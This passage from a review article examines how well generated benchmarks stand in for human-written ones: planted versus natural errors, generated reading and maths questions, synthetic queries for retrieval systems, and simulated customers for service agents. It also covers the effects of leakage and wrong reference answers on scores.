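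F1 also depends on how common errors are. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned detectors on sets of questions that models often answered wrongly. They scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other sets with many errors, but 0.06 on common-sense questions, where only 2.5% of answers were wrong. Flagging every answer as wrong would score about 0.05 on the common-sense questions and 0.96 on the scientific ones, where 93% of answers were wrong.

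### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classifies benchmarks of false statements by how the errors arose. In a natural benchmark, models do an ordinary task and people mark the errors afterwards. A semi-natural benchmark also contains genuine model errors, but its creators make errors likely, for example by withholding a document the model needs to answer a question. In a synthetic benchmark, such as *HalluPeer*, a person or program inserts the errors.

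Semi-natural errors let researchers study a weakness without waiting for it to appear, but they over-represent the errors that the arranged conditions provoke. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, but they report no measurements of the difference.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with a model's own errors, using a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers that its checks flag as doubtful. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. For the kinds that a language model had to judge, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the altered answers. But it withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers, so it barely distinguished the model's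 own errors from correct answers.

These categories describe errors made by models. The models that generated the exam answers in *RealMath-Eval* were trying to solve the problems, so their errors count as natural, but their answers were still easier to grade than the students' answers. Natural model errors are suitable for testing a tool that monitors a model, but a tool for marking students' work should be tested on students' errors.

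Some detectors trained on synthetic errors have worked on real-world false statements. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert false or misleading material into news articles, and trained detectors on the results. They then tested the detectors on 290 stories that a Kazakh fact-checking organisation had found to be false and 290 genuine articles. The detectors' F1 scores, averaged over true and false items, were between 0.82 and 0.88.

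The detectors may have achieved this partly by judging style, since they had only the text and no evidence to check it against. One of them also flagged every article that a model had reworded without changing the facts. Machine style cannot explain success on stories that people wrote, but a detector could have told many of the false items from the genuine articles by format. The genuine articles all came from established news outlets, while the false items included claims in whatever form they had circulated.

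### What a taxonomy guarantees

A generator that works through a taxonomy of errors will produce every type in it. But the taxonomy may be incomplete, as with the catalogues of C errors, and it doesn't determine how common each type is, how subtle the errors are or what surrounds them.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei into 11 categories, then wrote rules to insert errors from seven of those categories into other articles. Because the categories came from real errors, their coverage can be calculated. The seven account for 173 of the 234 corrections, or 74%. About half of the rest were wrong phrases that could not be imitated by replacing a single word.

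A taxonomy based on models' errors would have left out more. Three categories make up 21% of the corrections: wrong units, numbers of the wrong magnitude, and wrong Japanese characters that sound like the right ones. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one case from these categories among 620 false answers in two collections of model errors.

GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 52% at finding the erroneous words in the altered articles, but 16.9% on 147 real corrections. The mix of error types does not easily explain the gap, since names make up 45% of the inserted errors and 33% of the corresponding real ones. A likelier explanation is that the real errors are subtler, because they had all got past the newspaper's editors. For the same reason, they may be harder to find than the errors in an ordinary draft, so a tool that editors use before publication might do better than 16.9%.

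*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much errors of the same type can vary in how hard they are to detect. The researchers inserted errors into real papers at several levels of severity, from subtle to blatant, and detection rose with severity for most types of error. A benchmark's creators can therefore raise or lower its scores considerably by changing the severity of the errors, even if they keep the same types.

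Evidence that a type of error occurs in real text can also depend on the taxonomy it is used to support. The 11 false statements that experts confirmed in *HalluPeer* fall into eight of the nine broad categories, which Lin and colleagues take as support for their taxonomy. But a detector trained on that taxonomy chose the reviews for inspection, so the experts were less likely to see errors of other kinds. And 11 errors can cover at most 11 of the 205 narrow types.

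It is harder to find out how often each type of error occurs than to find out which types occur. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested reviewing systems on 100 errors planted in papers, and suggests a way to estimate how common each type is in real papers. If a system catches 10% of the planted errors of some type, the number in real papers would be about ten times the number it finds there. This estimate is right only if natural errors of that type are as easy to find as planted ones, which the paper says is unknown.

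Asking for more variety does not necessarily make generated errors more like real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the models' imitation errors were more varied on the problems that students found hardest, but also less like the students' own.

Even generated errors that exactly match real ones may not have the same effect. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into worked multiplications to train a model to correct itself. The program that inserted the errors could reproduce, symbol for symbol, nearly all of a sample of 100 errors the model had made itself, but the training still failed. This is possibly because an inserted error interrupts working that was otherwise going well, instead of following from the earlier working as the model's own errors do.

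## Generated exam questions compared with human-written ones

Gill and colleagues had a language model do the same task as the human question writers for two established reading comprehension tests, CondaQA and DROP, and compared the two sets of questions. They found the generated questions mostly valid but easier for models to answer.

### Two reading tests and their generated versions

Both tests ask questions about passages from Wikipedia. In CondaQA (2022), the questions are about negation. One passage describes a star near the south celestial pole that is barely visible on a clear night and lies more than one degree from the pole. A human writer asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. GPT-4-Turbo generated a question about whether the star would be reliable for navigators under cloudy skies or in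 light-polluted areas. A model can answer the generated question without reading the passage, because clouds make any star unreliable for navigation.

DROP (2019) tests counting and arithmetic. One passage recounts an American football game with five touchdowns. The human-written question asks how many more yards the last touchdown covered than the first, so the reader has to put the touchdowns in order and subtract. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which the passage already states by describing his final catch as "his second of the game".

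Both tests also include edited versions of passages or questions, which show whether a model is reasoning or guessing. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. An edited version says the guitar was destroyed too, so the answer to "Could he use his guitar after the fire?" changes from yes to no. A full CondaQA bundle is one question asked about four versions of a passage, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers all four correctly. In DROP, the edits that Gill and colleagues used for scoring add a step to the question.

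### Writing eight questions and keeping one

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that the original human writers had received. The model followed them poorly, and only 4 of the first 16 CondaQA questions it wrote alone were valid. The researchers then wrote prompts that divide the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model identifies what the passage negates, considers what follows from the negation, and then writes a question.

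The largest improvement for CondaQA came from filtering. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and a language model then checked each one against the requirements in further calls. One filter rejected CondaQA questions that only restated the negation, and another rejected DROP questions that needed outside knowledge. The researchers kept the first question that passed every filter.

One of the researchers then judged the results by hand and found that 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions were valid. The DROP prompt had scored 16 out of 16 in an earlier trial, but a prompt that is right 88.7% of the time would get a perfect score in about 15% of such trials. Validity also varied by type of edit, from 98.2% for edits that removed a negation to 65% for those that added a step to a DROP question.

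A developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one test will work for another. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning to the prompt raised the validity of the generated questions from 44% to 75% on DROP but lowered it from 81% to 38% on CondaQA.

### What sixteen researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues recruited 16 researchers in natural language processing. Each saw human-written and generated items side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better fitted the test's specification.

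The researchers preferred the generated question in 11 of 31 CondaQA comparisons and the human-written one in 10. In 32 DROP comparisons, they preferred the generated question 8 times and the human-written one 6 times. They rated the remaining pairs equally good or equally bad. They also preferred the generated version for most types of edit, but for edits that add a step to a DROP question, they chose the human version 11 times and the generated one 6 times.

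The generated questions have a clearer lead, 8 to 3 and 7 to 1, among pairs in which both the participant and one of the study's authors judged the generated question valid. But the human-written questions did not have to meet this condition, so the comparison is between the better generated questions and all the human ones. The study is better evidence that the two kinds look equally good than that experts prefer generated questions. Even so, a developer who relied on expert inspection would have little reason to reject the generated set.

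### How much easier the questions were

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only generated questions that one of them had judged valid. Three paid annotators answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least two agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions and 66 DROP questions. Five models answered these questions and human-written ones from the original tests.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
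|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA figures are accuracy. The DROP figures are F1, which here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the recorded answer. If the answer is a number, the model gets either full marks or zero.

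The models scored 0 to 14 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones for CondaQA, and 17 to 24 points higher for DROP. GPT-4-Turbo gained no more than the others, so the gains don't come simply from a model's advantage on questions it wrote itself.

The gains on DROP are probably too large, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test set, which is 1.7 points below its score on the generated questions. Using a larger set of human-written questions for the comparison reduces o3-mini's gain from 16.6 points to 6.6. Gill and colleagues had sampled human questions that already had an edited version with an extra step, and they could not establish why the sampled questions were so hard.

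The right comparison for DROP depends on why the sample is hard. The generated questions are about the same passages as the sample, so if those passages are difficult, the larger gains are the fair estimate. If other researchers instead happened to pick difficult questions to edit, the smaller gains are the fair estimate. Some DROP passages have as many as 70 human-written questions, so testing models on the other questions about the same passages would settle this. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, since o3-mini and Llama 3.3 scored about the same on the sample as on the whole development set.

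Llama 3.3 is the main exception. It barely improved on CondaQA, and its consistency on full bundles fell from 51.2% on the human-written questions to 36.4% on the generated ones. This drop appeared when the researchers asked about all four passages in one conversation. When they asked about each passage separately, Llama's consistency was nearly the same on human-written bundles (27.9%) and generated ones (27.3%).

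The models' ranking on DROP was the same for both kinds of question. On CondaQA it changed completely, with GPT-4o moving from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. But with 59 questions, the 95% confidence interval around each score is about ten points either way, wider than the gap between first and last place on the generated set. When the researchers asked about each passage separately, Qwen2.5 rose from last to first instead, and only two questions separated the top model from the bottom one. The CondaQA result is stronger evidence that a small, easy test ranks similar models badly than that generated questions favour the wrong models.

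### Why a valid question can be easy

Gill and colleagues did not include difficulty in their criteria for a valid question. A DROP question has to require reasoning about quantities, and counting two touchdowns qualifies. The original writers also had to write questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension program, could not answer. Gill and colleagues removed that condition, so the human-written questions had passed a test of difficulty that the generated ones did not have to pass.

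Human writers also interpreted the instructions more loosely and added their own detail. Their CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones. For DROP, 97% of the generated questions had numerical answers, compared with 77% of the human-written sample.

Extra words make a question harder if they add a condition the model has to check, but easier if they add clues to the answer. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compared generated and human-written questions on 12 question-answering datasets and found that models scored slightly higher on the generated ones, which were longer. The longest questions tended to be the easiest. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such detailed questions that every evaluated model scored near 100%.

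Gill and colleagues raise the possibility that the methods used to make the questions valid also made them easier. A valid question passes their filters only if a language model classifies it as valid, which may be less likely for an unusual question than a plain one. Requiring two of three annotators to agree on the answer could also remove difficult questions, since people disagree about those as well as ambiguous ones. The researchers did not make the comparison needed to test this, between valid questions written with and without the filters.

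### Making BenchMaker's questions harder

Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence on this trade-off by measuring the effect of each step in their system, BenchMaker. The table shows results for questions modelled on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The error rate is the average for a group of models on the hardest part of each test. The validity score comes from a judge model and is set so that the human-written problems score 1.

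| Version | Error rate | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63.5% | 0.67 |
| With steps to increase variety | 62.8% | 0.62 |
| With two self-checks added | 51.5% | 1.02 |
| With hard examples to build on | 68.3% | 0.99 |
| With advice on writing hard questions | 76.8% | 0.93 |
| Human-written MATH problems | 75.2% | 1.00 |

The self-checks raised validity and lowered the error rate, either by correcting wrong answers or by favouring easier questions. The last two steps made the test slightly harder than the human-written one but reduced its validity somewhat.

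Asking the generator for difficult questions had almost no effect. On questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the difficulty requested and the error rate was 0.02. The correlation was 0.09 when the generator rated the questions' difficulty afterwards. Yuan and colleagues got a much better measure, with a correlation of 0.42, by having the generator answer each question several times and counting how often it disagreed with the recorded answer. BenchMaker then shows the generator the questions with the most disagreement and asks for harder ones.

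The weakness of this method is that a wrong recorded answer also causes disagreement. If a question's recorded answer is wrong and the generator solves the question correctly every time, BenchMaker treats it as extremely difficult and may use it as a model for later questions. Some of the difficulty added in the last two steps may therefore come from wrong recorded answers.

The hand check that found 6 faulty questions among 80 (7.5%) doesn't rule this out. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 16%, and the faulty questions may not be evenly spread. If all six were in the hardest fifth, 37.5% of that fifth would be faulty. The judge model could check far more questions, but it caught only three of the six and flagged two sound ones.

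The case for BenchMaker is stronger when the aim is to compare models. It needs only a short description of what to test, and rewording the description hardly changes the results. The correlation between models' accuracy on the generated questions and on MATH was 0.69 with the simple prompt and 0.94 with the full system. So besides lowering scores, the additional steps brought the differences between models closer to those on the human-written test. A developer who needs an inexpensive first comparison of a dozen models could reasonably use such a test.

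### Higher scores on MMLU, lower scores on GSM8K

Generated versions of well-known exams have produced both higher and lower scores than the originals. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DataGen*, had several models write new questions in the style of MMLU and three other public benchmarks. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The table shows how seven models' average accuracy changed from the original questions to the generated ones. (The two sets of seven differ by one model, since neither generator answered its own questions.)

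| Benchmark | Questions by GPT-4 | Questions by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −11 points | −36 points |
| MMLU | +15 points | +13 points |
| TruthfulQA | +21 points | +17 points |
| HellaSwag | +5 points | +5 points |

All these models are now obsolete, and some of the figures are unreliable. For example, ChatGPT's accuracy on the original TruthfulQA questions is 82.5% in one comparison and 43.2% in the other. But every model scored higher on GPT-4's version of MMLU than on the original, and nearly every model scored lower on GPT-4's version of GSM8K.

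Huang and colleagues suggest that the generated MMLU questions were less challenging because the models already had the knowledge to answer them. A generator working from memory will mostly produce questions about facts it can recall, and other models trained on similar text can probably recall them too. In mathematics, however, a generator can easily write a problem it can't solve. Only 44% of GPT-4's original answers to its GSM8K-style problems were right. The researchers then had the model write a short program to solve each problem and used the program's answer instead. This raised the share of correct answers to 92% according to the paper's text, or 88% according to a table.

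Even after that correction, errors in the recorded answers explain much of the drop. Claude 3 scored 95.3% on the original GSM8K and 77.8% on GPT-4's version, a fall of 17.5 points. If 8% to 12% of the recorded answers were wrong, a model that solved 95.3% of the problems would score 84% to 88%. Those errors would account for 8 to 11 points of the fall even if the new problems were no harder.

The scores on Claude 3 Opus's problems look even more like the result of wrong recorded answers. All seven models scored between 46% and 54% of what they scored on the original problems, from GPT-4 (94.7% to 50.8%) down to the weaker Mistral 7B (31.3% to 15.8%). If about half the recorded answers were wrong, every model's score would fall by about half, whereas harder problems would normally lower a weak model's score proportionally more than a strong one's. Huang and colleagues instead describe these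 problems as more challenging and suggest that some models may have trained on text written by GPT-4.

Developers can also deliberately lower the scores on generated questions. Huang and colleagues rephrased MMLU-style questions generated by GPT-4 and added irrelevant context and more wrong options. Average accuracy fell from 81% to 62%, close to the 66% on the original MMLU. Reaching a similar average this way doesn't mean the generated questions test the same knowledge.

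### How leakage confuses the comparison

The original questions in these comparisons were public, and any leakage raises the score on the original, which makes a new test look harder by comparison. Roughly,

generated score − original score = *E* − *L* − *W*,

where *E* is how many points easier the generated questions are, *L* is how many points leakage adds to the original score, and *W* is how many points wrong answers take off the generated score. The comparison gives only the total. If the generated questions are 8 points easier and leakage adds 8 points to the original score, the two scores will be equal and the generated test will seem accurate.

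*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites a measurement of how much leakage raises scores on GSM8K. Researchers built a new set of problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, and models' accuracy fell by up to eight points. If leakage raised Claude 3's score by eight points, leakage and incorrect reference answers together could explain its whole 17.5-point fall on the generated GSM8K problems. The lower scores on those problems are therefore poor evidence that they were harder.

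Leakage can't explain why models score higher on generated MMLU questions, because it would raise scores on the human-written ones. Wrong answers in the generated set would usually lower scores on it, unless the evaluated models share the generator's mistakes. The generated questions were therefore probably easier by at least the 15 points observed. DROP and CondaQA had also been public for years, so the true effect on CondaQA may be larger than Gill and colleagues measured. They checked only whether GPT-4-Turbo had copied the originals, and found that 9 of 50 generated DROP questions and none of 50 generated CondaQA questions paraphrased an existing one.

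Researchers can separate the effects of leakage and difficulty if they have people write new questions at the same time as the generator does, but not if they only generate new ones. If the new human-written questions are as hard as the old ones, the difference between a model's scores on the two sets estimates the effect of leakage. The difference between its scores on the new human-written questions and the generated ones shows whether the generated ones are easier.

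Leakage may also have contributed to the lower scores on the MMLU-style questions in *YourBench*, but faulty questions are at least as likely a cause. In a separate check of questions the software had written from other documents, human raters judged about 85% valid. If the same was true of the MMLU-style questions, and models could only guess among four options on the invalid ones, Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 78.8% on the original, would score 0.85 × 78.8 + 0.15 × 25, or 70.7%, on the generated questions. Its actual average on them was 70.8%.

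The close match is partly luck, because results differed greatly between subjects. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80% on the generated anatomy questions and 72% on the originals, so the generated ones were easier. In another subject, the four largest models scored between 83% and 92% on the original questions but only 49% to 52% on the generated ones. Many of the generated questions they missed may have a wrong answer marked as correct or no correct answer at all, although they could also ask about details that none of the models knows. The identical model rankings in *YourBench* come from averages over seven subjects. For individual subjects, the correlation between scores on the original and generated questions was only 0.38.

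### Newer generators

Gill and colleagues used a model from April 2024, and current models write much better questions. Evidence on whether those questions are also hard enough is mostly indirect. Majurski and Matuszek had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, write questions from textbooks in six MMLU-Pro subjects. Models' accuracy on these questions had a correlation of 0.78 with their accuracy on the original MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 120 generated questions they checked, 9 (7.5%) were faulty, the same rate as in BenchMaker.

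*CHIMERA* (2026) compares problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. Two judge models ranked the generated problems higher on average for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. Like the 16 researchers, the judges assessed quality. This comparison did not measure how often models solve the problems.

Bommarito's own benchmark uses a wider range of recent generators, though it consists of documents to classify and retrieve rather than exam questions. Twenty-five models wrote 62,899 documents to specifications such as subject and genre. The evaluated programs ranked similarly on these documents and on real texts (passages from published books and library records), but their absolute scores differed. Bommarito warns against using scores on the generated documents to estimate accuracy on a real catalogue.

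Better models may not be better at judging difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to write 385 hard programming problems and then rate their difficulty. It rated 384 medium, although it had rated most real hard problems easy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compares models' ratings of questions from a large reading and writing exam with the questions' measured difficulty. All the models had trouble identifying the hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate difficulty. As models improve, more of the exam becomes easy for them, so their ratings are a poor guide to how hard a question is for people or weaker models.

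## Generated user requests compared with requests from real people

People who want help from a university or a shop leave out details, ask about the same few topics, and ask for things that no document contains, whereas an exam question normally states everything the reader needs. Researchers have compared generated and real requests for AI assistants that answer questions from a collection of documents and for AI agents that serve customers.

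### Students' questions to a university chatbot

In an assistant that answers from documents, a program called a retriever searches the collection for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. To test such a system before anyone uses it, developers often have a language model read the documents and write questions about them.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology and compared generated questions with students' own. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered.

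The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?".

Two people who knew the documents well matched each student's question to the page that answers it. For 157 questions (49%) they found no such page, because the answer depended on live data or the student's own circumstances, or because the question was too vague. The other 165 questions matched only 53 pages, and a quarter of those questions matched a single page, the academic calendar. The generated questions were spread much more evenly across 165 pages.

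The benchmark covers 92.5% of the students' questions if they are sorted by topic, since the only topic missing is the academic calendar. But coverage falls to about 44% if questions that can't be answered from the documents count as a separate kind, because the benchmark has none of those either.

Kucia and Gawlik then measured how often the right page was among a retriever's first five results. They tested a dense retriever, which converts the question and each page into lists of numbers representing their meaning and returns the closest pages. They ran it on two databases, ChromaDB and Qdrant. They also tested a hybrid version that added keyword search, which favours pages containing the question's exact words.

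| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

All three scored 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions. The larger number of generated questions does not explain the gap. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the hybrid retriever never scored below 82%. The mix of topics does not fully explain it either, because the gap appeared within six of the seven largest topics that the two sets share. The exception was class schedules, where the students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page.

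Even the lower scores overstate how well the system performs, because they leave out the 157 questions that no single page answers. The best retriever found the right page for 90 of all 322 questions, or 28%. When no single page answers a question, a good assistant would have to ask for clarification, admit that it does not know, or refer the student to a person. The generated questions cannot test these responses, because each question was generated from a page that answers it.

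A much simpler system would have done just as well. Returning the same five pages every time, whatever the question, also scores 54.5% on the students' questions if the pages are the five most requested ones. The same trick scores only 23.3% on the generated questions. (A developer would have to know in advance which pages students want most.)

### Choosing a slower retriever

Anyone relying on the generated questions would choose the hybrid retriever, which scored 4.7 points above the next best. It is also the slowest, taking 1.7 times as long as the dense retriever on the same database and eight times as long as the fastest option. A long question written from a page tends to repeat the page's words, which helps a keyword search find the page, but a short question such as "Timetable?" contains very little for the search to match.

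Kucia and Gawlik describe the ranking as inverted because the hybrid retriever came first on the generated questions but not on the students' questions. The inversion is weak evidence, since the scores of 54.5% and 52.7% differ by only three questions out of 165 (90 and 87). It is safer to conclude that the extra time brought no visible benefit, although an improvement of a few points could have gone undetected.

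On the students' questions, the hybrid and ChromaDB retrievers have identical scores on all five measures in the paper. That is unlikely for two different systems, so one row may be a copy of the other.

The students' questions are an imperfect record of real use because people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. If so, the true gap in length is smaller. The survey format is less likely to explain the difference in topics.

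### Rankings of retrievers and of answering models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tests rankings more directly, using four document collections. Two came from the software company Pegasystems, with questions that users had asked the company's own assistants. The other two were sets of questions with answers from Wikipedia. For each collection, the researchers compared 100 questions written by GPT-4o with 94 to 100 human ones. The systems consistently scored higher on the generated questions.

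The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Two benchmarks agree on a pair of systems if both rank the same system higher. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems form six pairs, so a single disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

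The first experiment compared four systems that differed only in how they retrieved passages. One used a single passage, one used up to five, and two used up to ten. Averaged over the four collections, tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 on two other similarity measures. This is good agreement, but the test was fairly easy. More passages usually produced better answers, so almost any set of questions would have ranked the systems similarly.

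For context precision, which measures whether the retriever puts the relevant passages first, the system rankings from generated and human questions barely agreed, with an average tau of 0.08. All four systems scored highly on the generated questions, because the top passage was usually enough to answer a question written from one document. On most of the human question sets, the system with a single passage did clearly worse. A developer relying on the generated questions could have concluded that one passage is enough.

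The second experiment compared five answering models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, using the same retriever. This time the generated and human questions often ranked the models differently, and tau was negative for some combinations of collection and measure. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that models differ in how they phrase answers, so their scores are more sensitive to how simple or specific the questions are.

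Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. With about 100 questions, models of similar quality will often swap ranks even if both sets of questions are equally good. The researchers could have estimated the effect of chance by splitting the human questions in half and comparing the two rankings. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the disagreement arises because the other questions were generated.

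Search engines show a similar pattern. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real search queries from a public test collection with 31 in the same collection written by GPT-4 or an older model, T5. The generated queries were longer, and search systems generally scored higher on them. When people judged the results, a query written by GPT-4 raised a system's score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for features such as the query's length and difficulty. The systems' rankings on the generated queries still agreed moderately to closely with their rankings on the real ones.

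### How much depends on the generator

These studies each used only one or two generators. Majurski and Matuszek tested 13 generators, and a mixture of questions from five of them, on 12 question-answering datasets. The table shows some of their results for multiple-choice questions. The first correlation compares accuracy on generated and human-written questions across all combinations of evaluated model and dataset. The second compares the rankings of the evaluated models.

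| Generator | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.823 | 0.923 |
| Mixture of five generators | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.797 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.276 | 0.753 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote overly detailed questions that let every model score near 100%, which explains its low correlation of scores. The small differences in score still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a benchmark with fewer questions would probably have missed those differences.

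A developer could not have predicted these results from the generators' general ability, since GPT-4.1 did worse than Llama 4 Maverick. Using several generators gives some protection against choosing a poor one. Llama 4 Maverick may have had an advantage because it had reworded the human-written questions used in the comparison, but Majurski and Matuszek report that the results changed little when other models did the rewording.

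The rewording limits how far the correlations apply to real users. Some of the datasets began as queries that people typed into search engines, but a model rewrote nearly all the questions so that they could be understood without the original passage. A question about which day "the game" was played became a longer one that named Super Bowl 50, the stadium and the city. This removes the brevity and vagueness that made the Warsaw students' questions so hard. The correlation of 0.743 therefore applies to carefully worded factual questions, and the figure for ordinary requests could be much lower.

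The rankings also agreed less when models wrote their own answers, as an assistant does, instead of choosing from a list. For the mixture of five generators, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.907 to 0.610.

### Customers played by a language model

A customer service agent has to hold a conversation, which a list of questions cannot test. In *τ-bench* (2024), one language model, called a user simulator, plays the customer while the evaluated model works as the agent for a shop or an airline.

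The simulator receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent has a list of company rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database. It has to find out what the customer wants, check what is available and make the exchange.

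When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer everything the task required. The agent must pass both checks, so exchanging the thermostat but not the keyboard counts as a failure.

In this benchmark, a simulator generates the customer's side of the conversation. A real customer might give the wrong order number, forget a second request or lose patience. If the simulator rarely does these things, the agent's job is easier than it would be with real customers.

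### Success with simulated and real customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two other simulators gave 67.8% and 71.3%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and individual runs with the two Claude models varied by about three points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, two developers using different simulators could report scores several points apart for the same agent.

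To compare the simulator with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent. They then chose three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks where the agent always failed to tasks where it always succeeded. The agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% when participants in the United States played the customer.

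The agent's overall success rates with the simulator and with people differed by five points, but the differences were larger on some groups of tasks and went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

The error on the hardest tasks is partly an effect of how the researchers chose them. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks labelled 0% may therefore have had a higher true success rate with the simulator, and none could have had a lower one. The 60% level is not biased in the same way, since luck could have moved tasks into it from above or below. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could shift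 the result considerably.

The simulation's accuracy also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The 50% success rate with simulated customers was almost exactly right on average for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43% and 47%.

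Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated users but only about a quarter of those with people. Users' mistakes caused 62% of the failures with people. A developer who studied only simulated conversations would therefore spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on helping it handle users' mistakes.

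Those user mistakes may also make the 45.2% figure lower than the agent's success rate would be with real customers. The participants were playing a role, and some probably misread or forgot part of an instruction. People who want to return their own luggage are less likely to forget what they came for.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, covered both the shop and the airline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators in place of the people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and the highest success rate was 77.8%, which overstated its performance with people by 14 points.

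The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% included polite expressions, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, which was to return an air purifier, the human participant typed little more than a name and postcode, made the agent ask again, and was unsure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same facts in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns.

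However, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor ability to follow the customer's instructions. A simulator that is too cooperative but sometimes fails to follow its instructions could produce the right success rate by accident, because the first fault raises the rate and the second lowers it.

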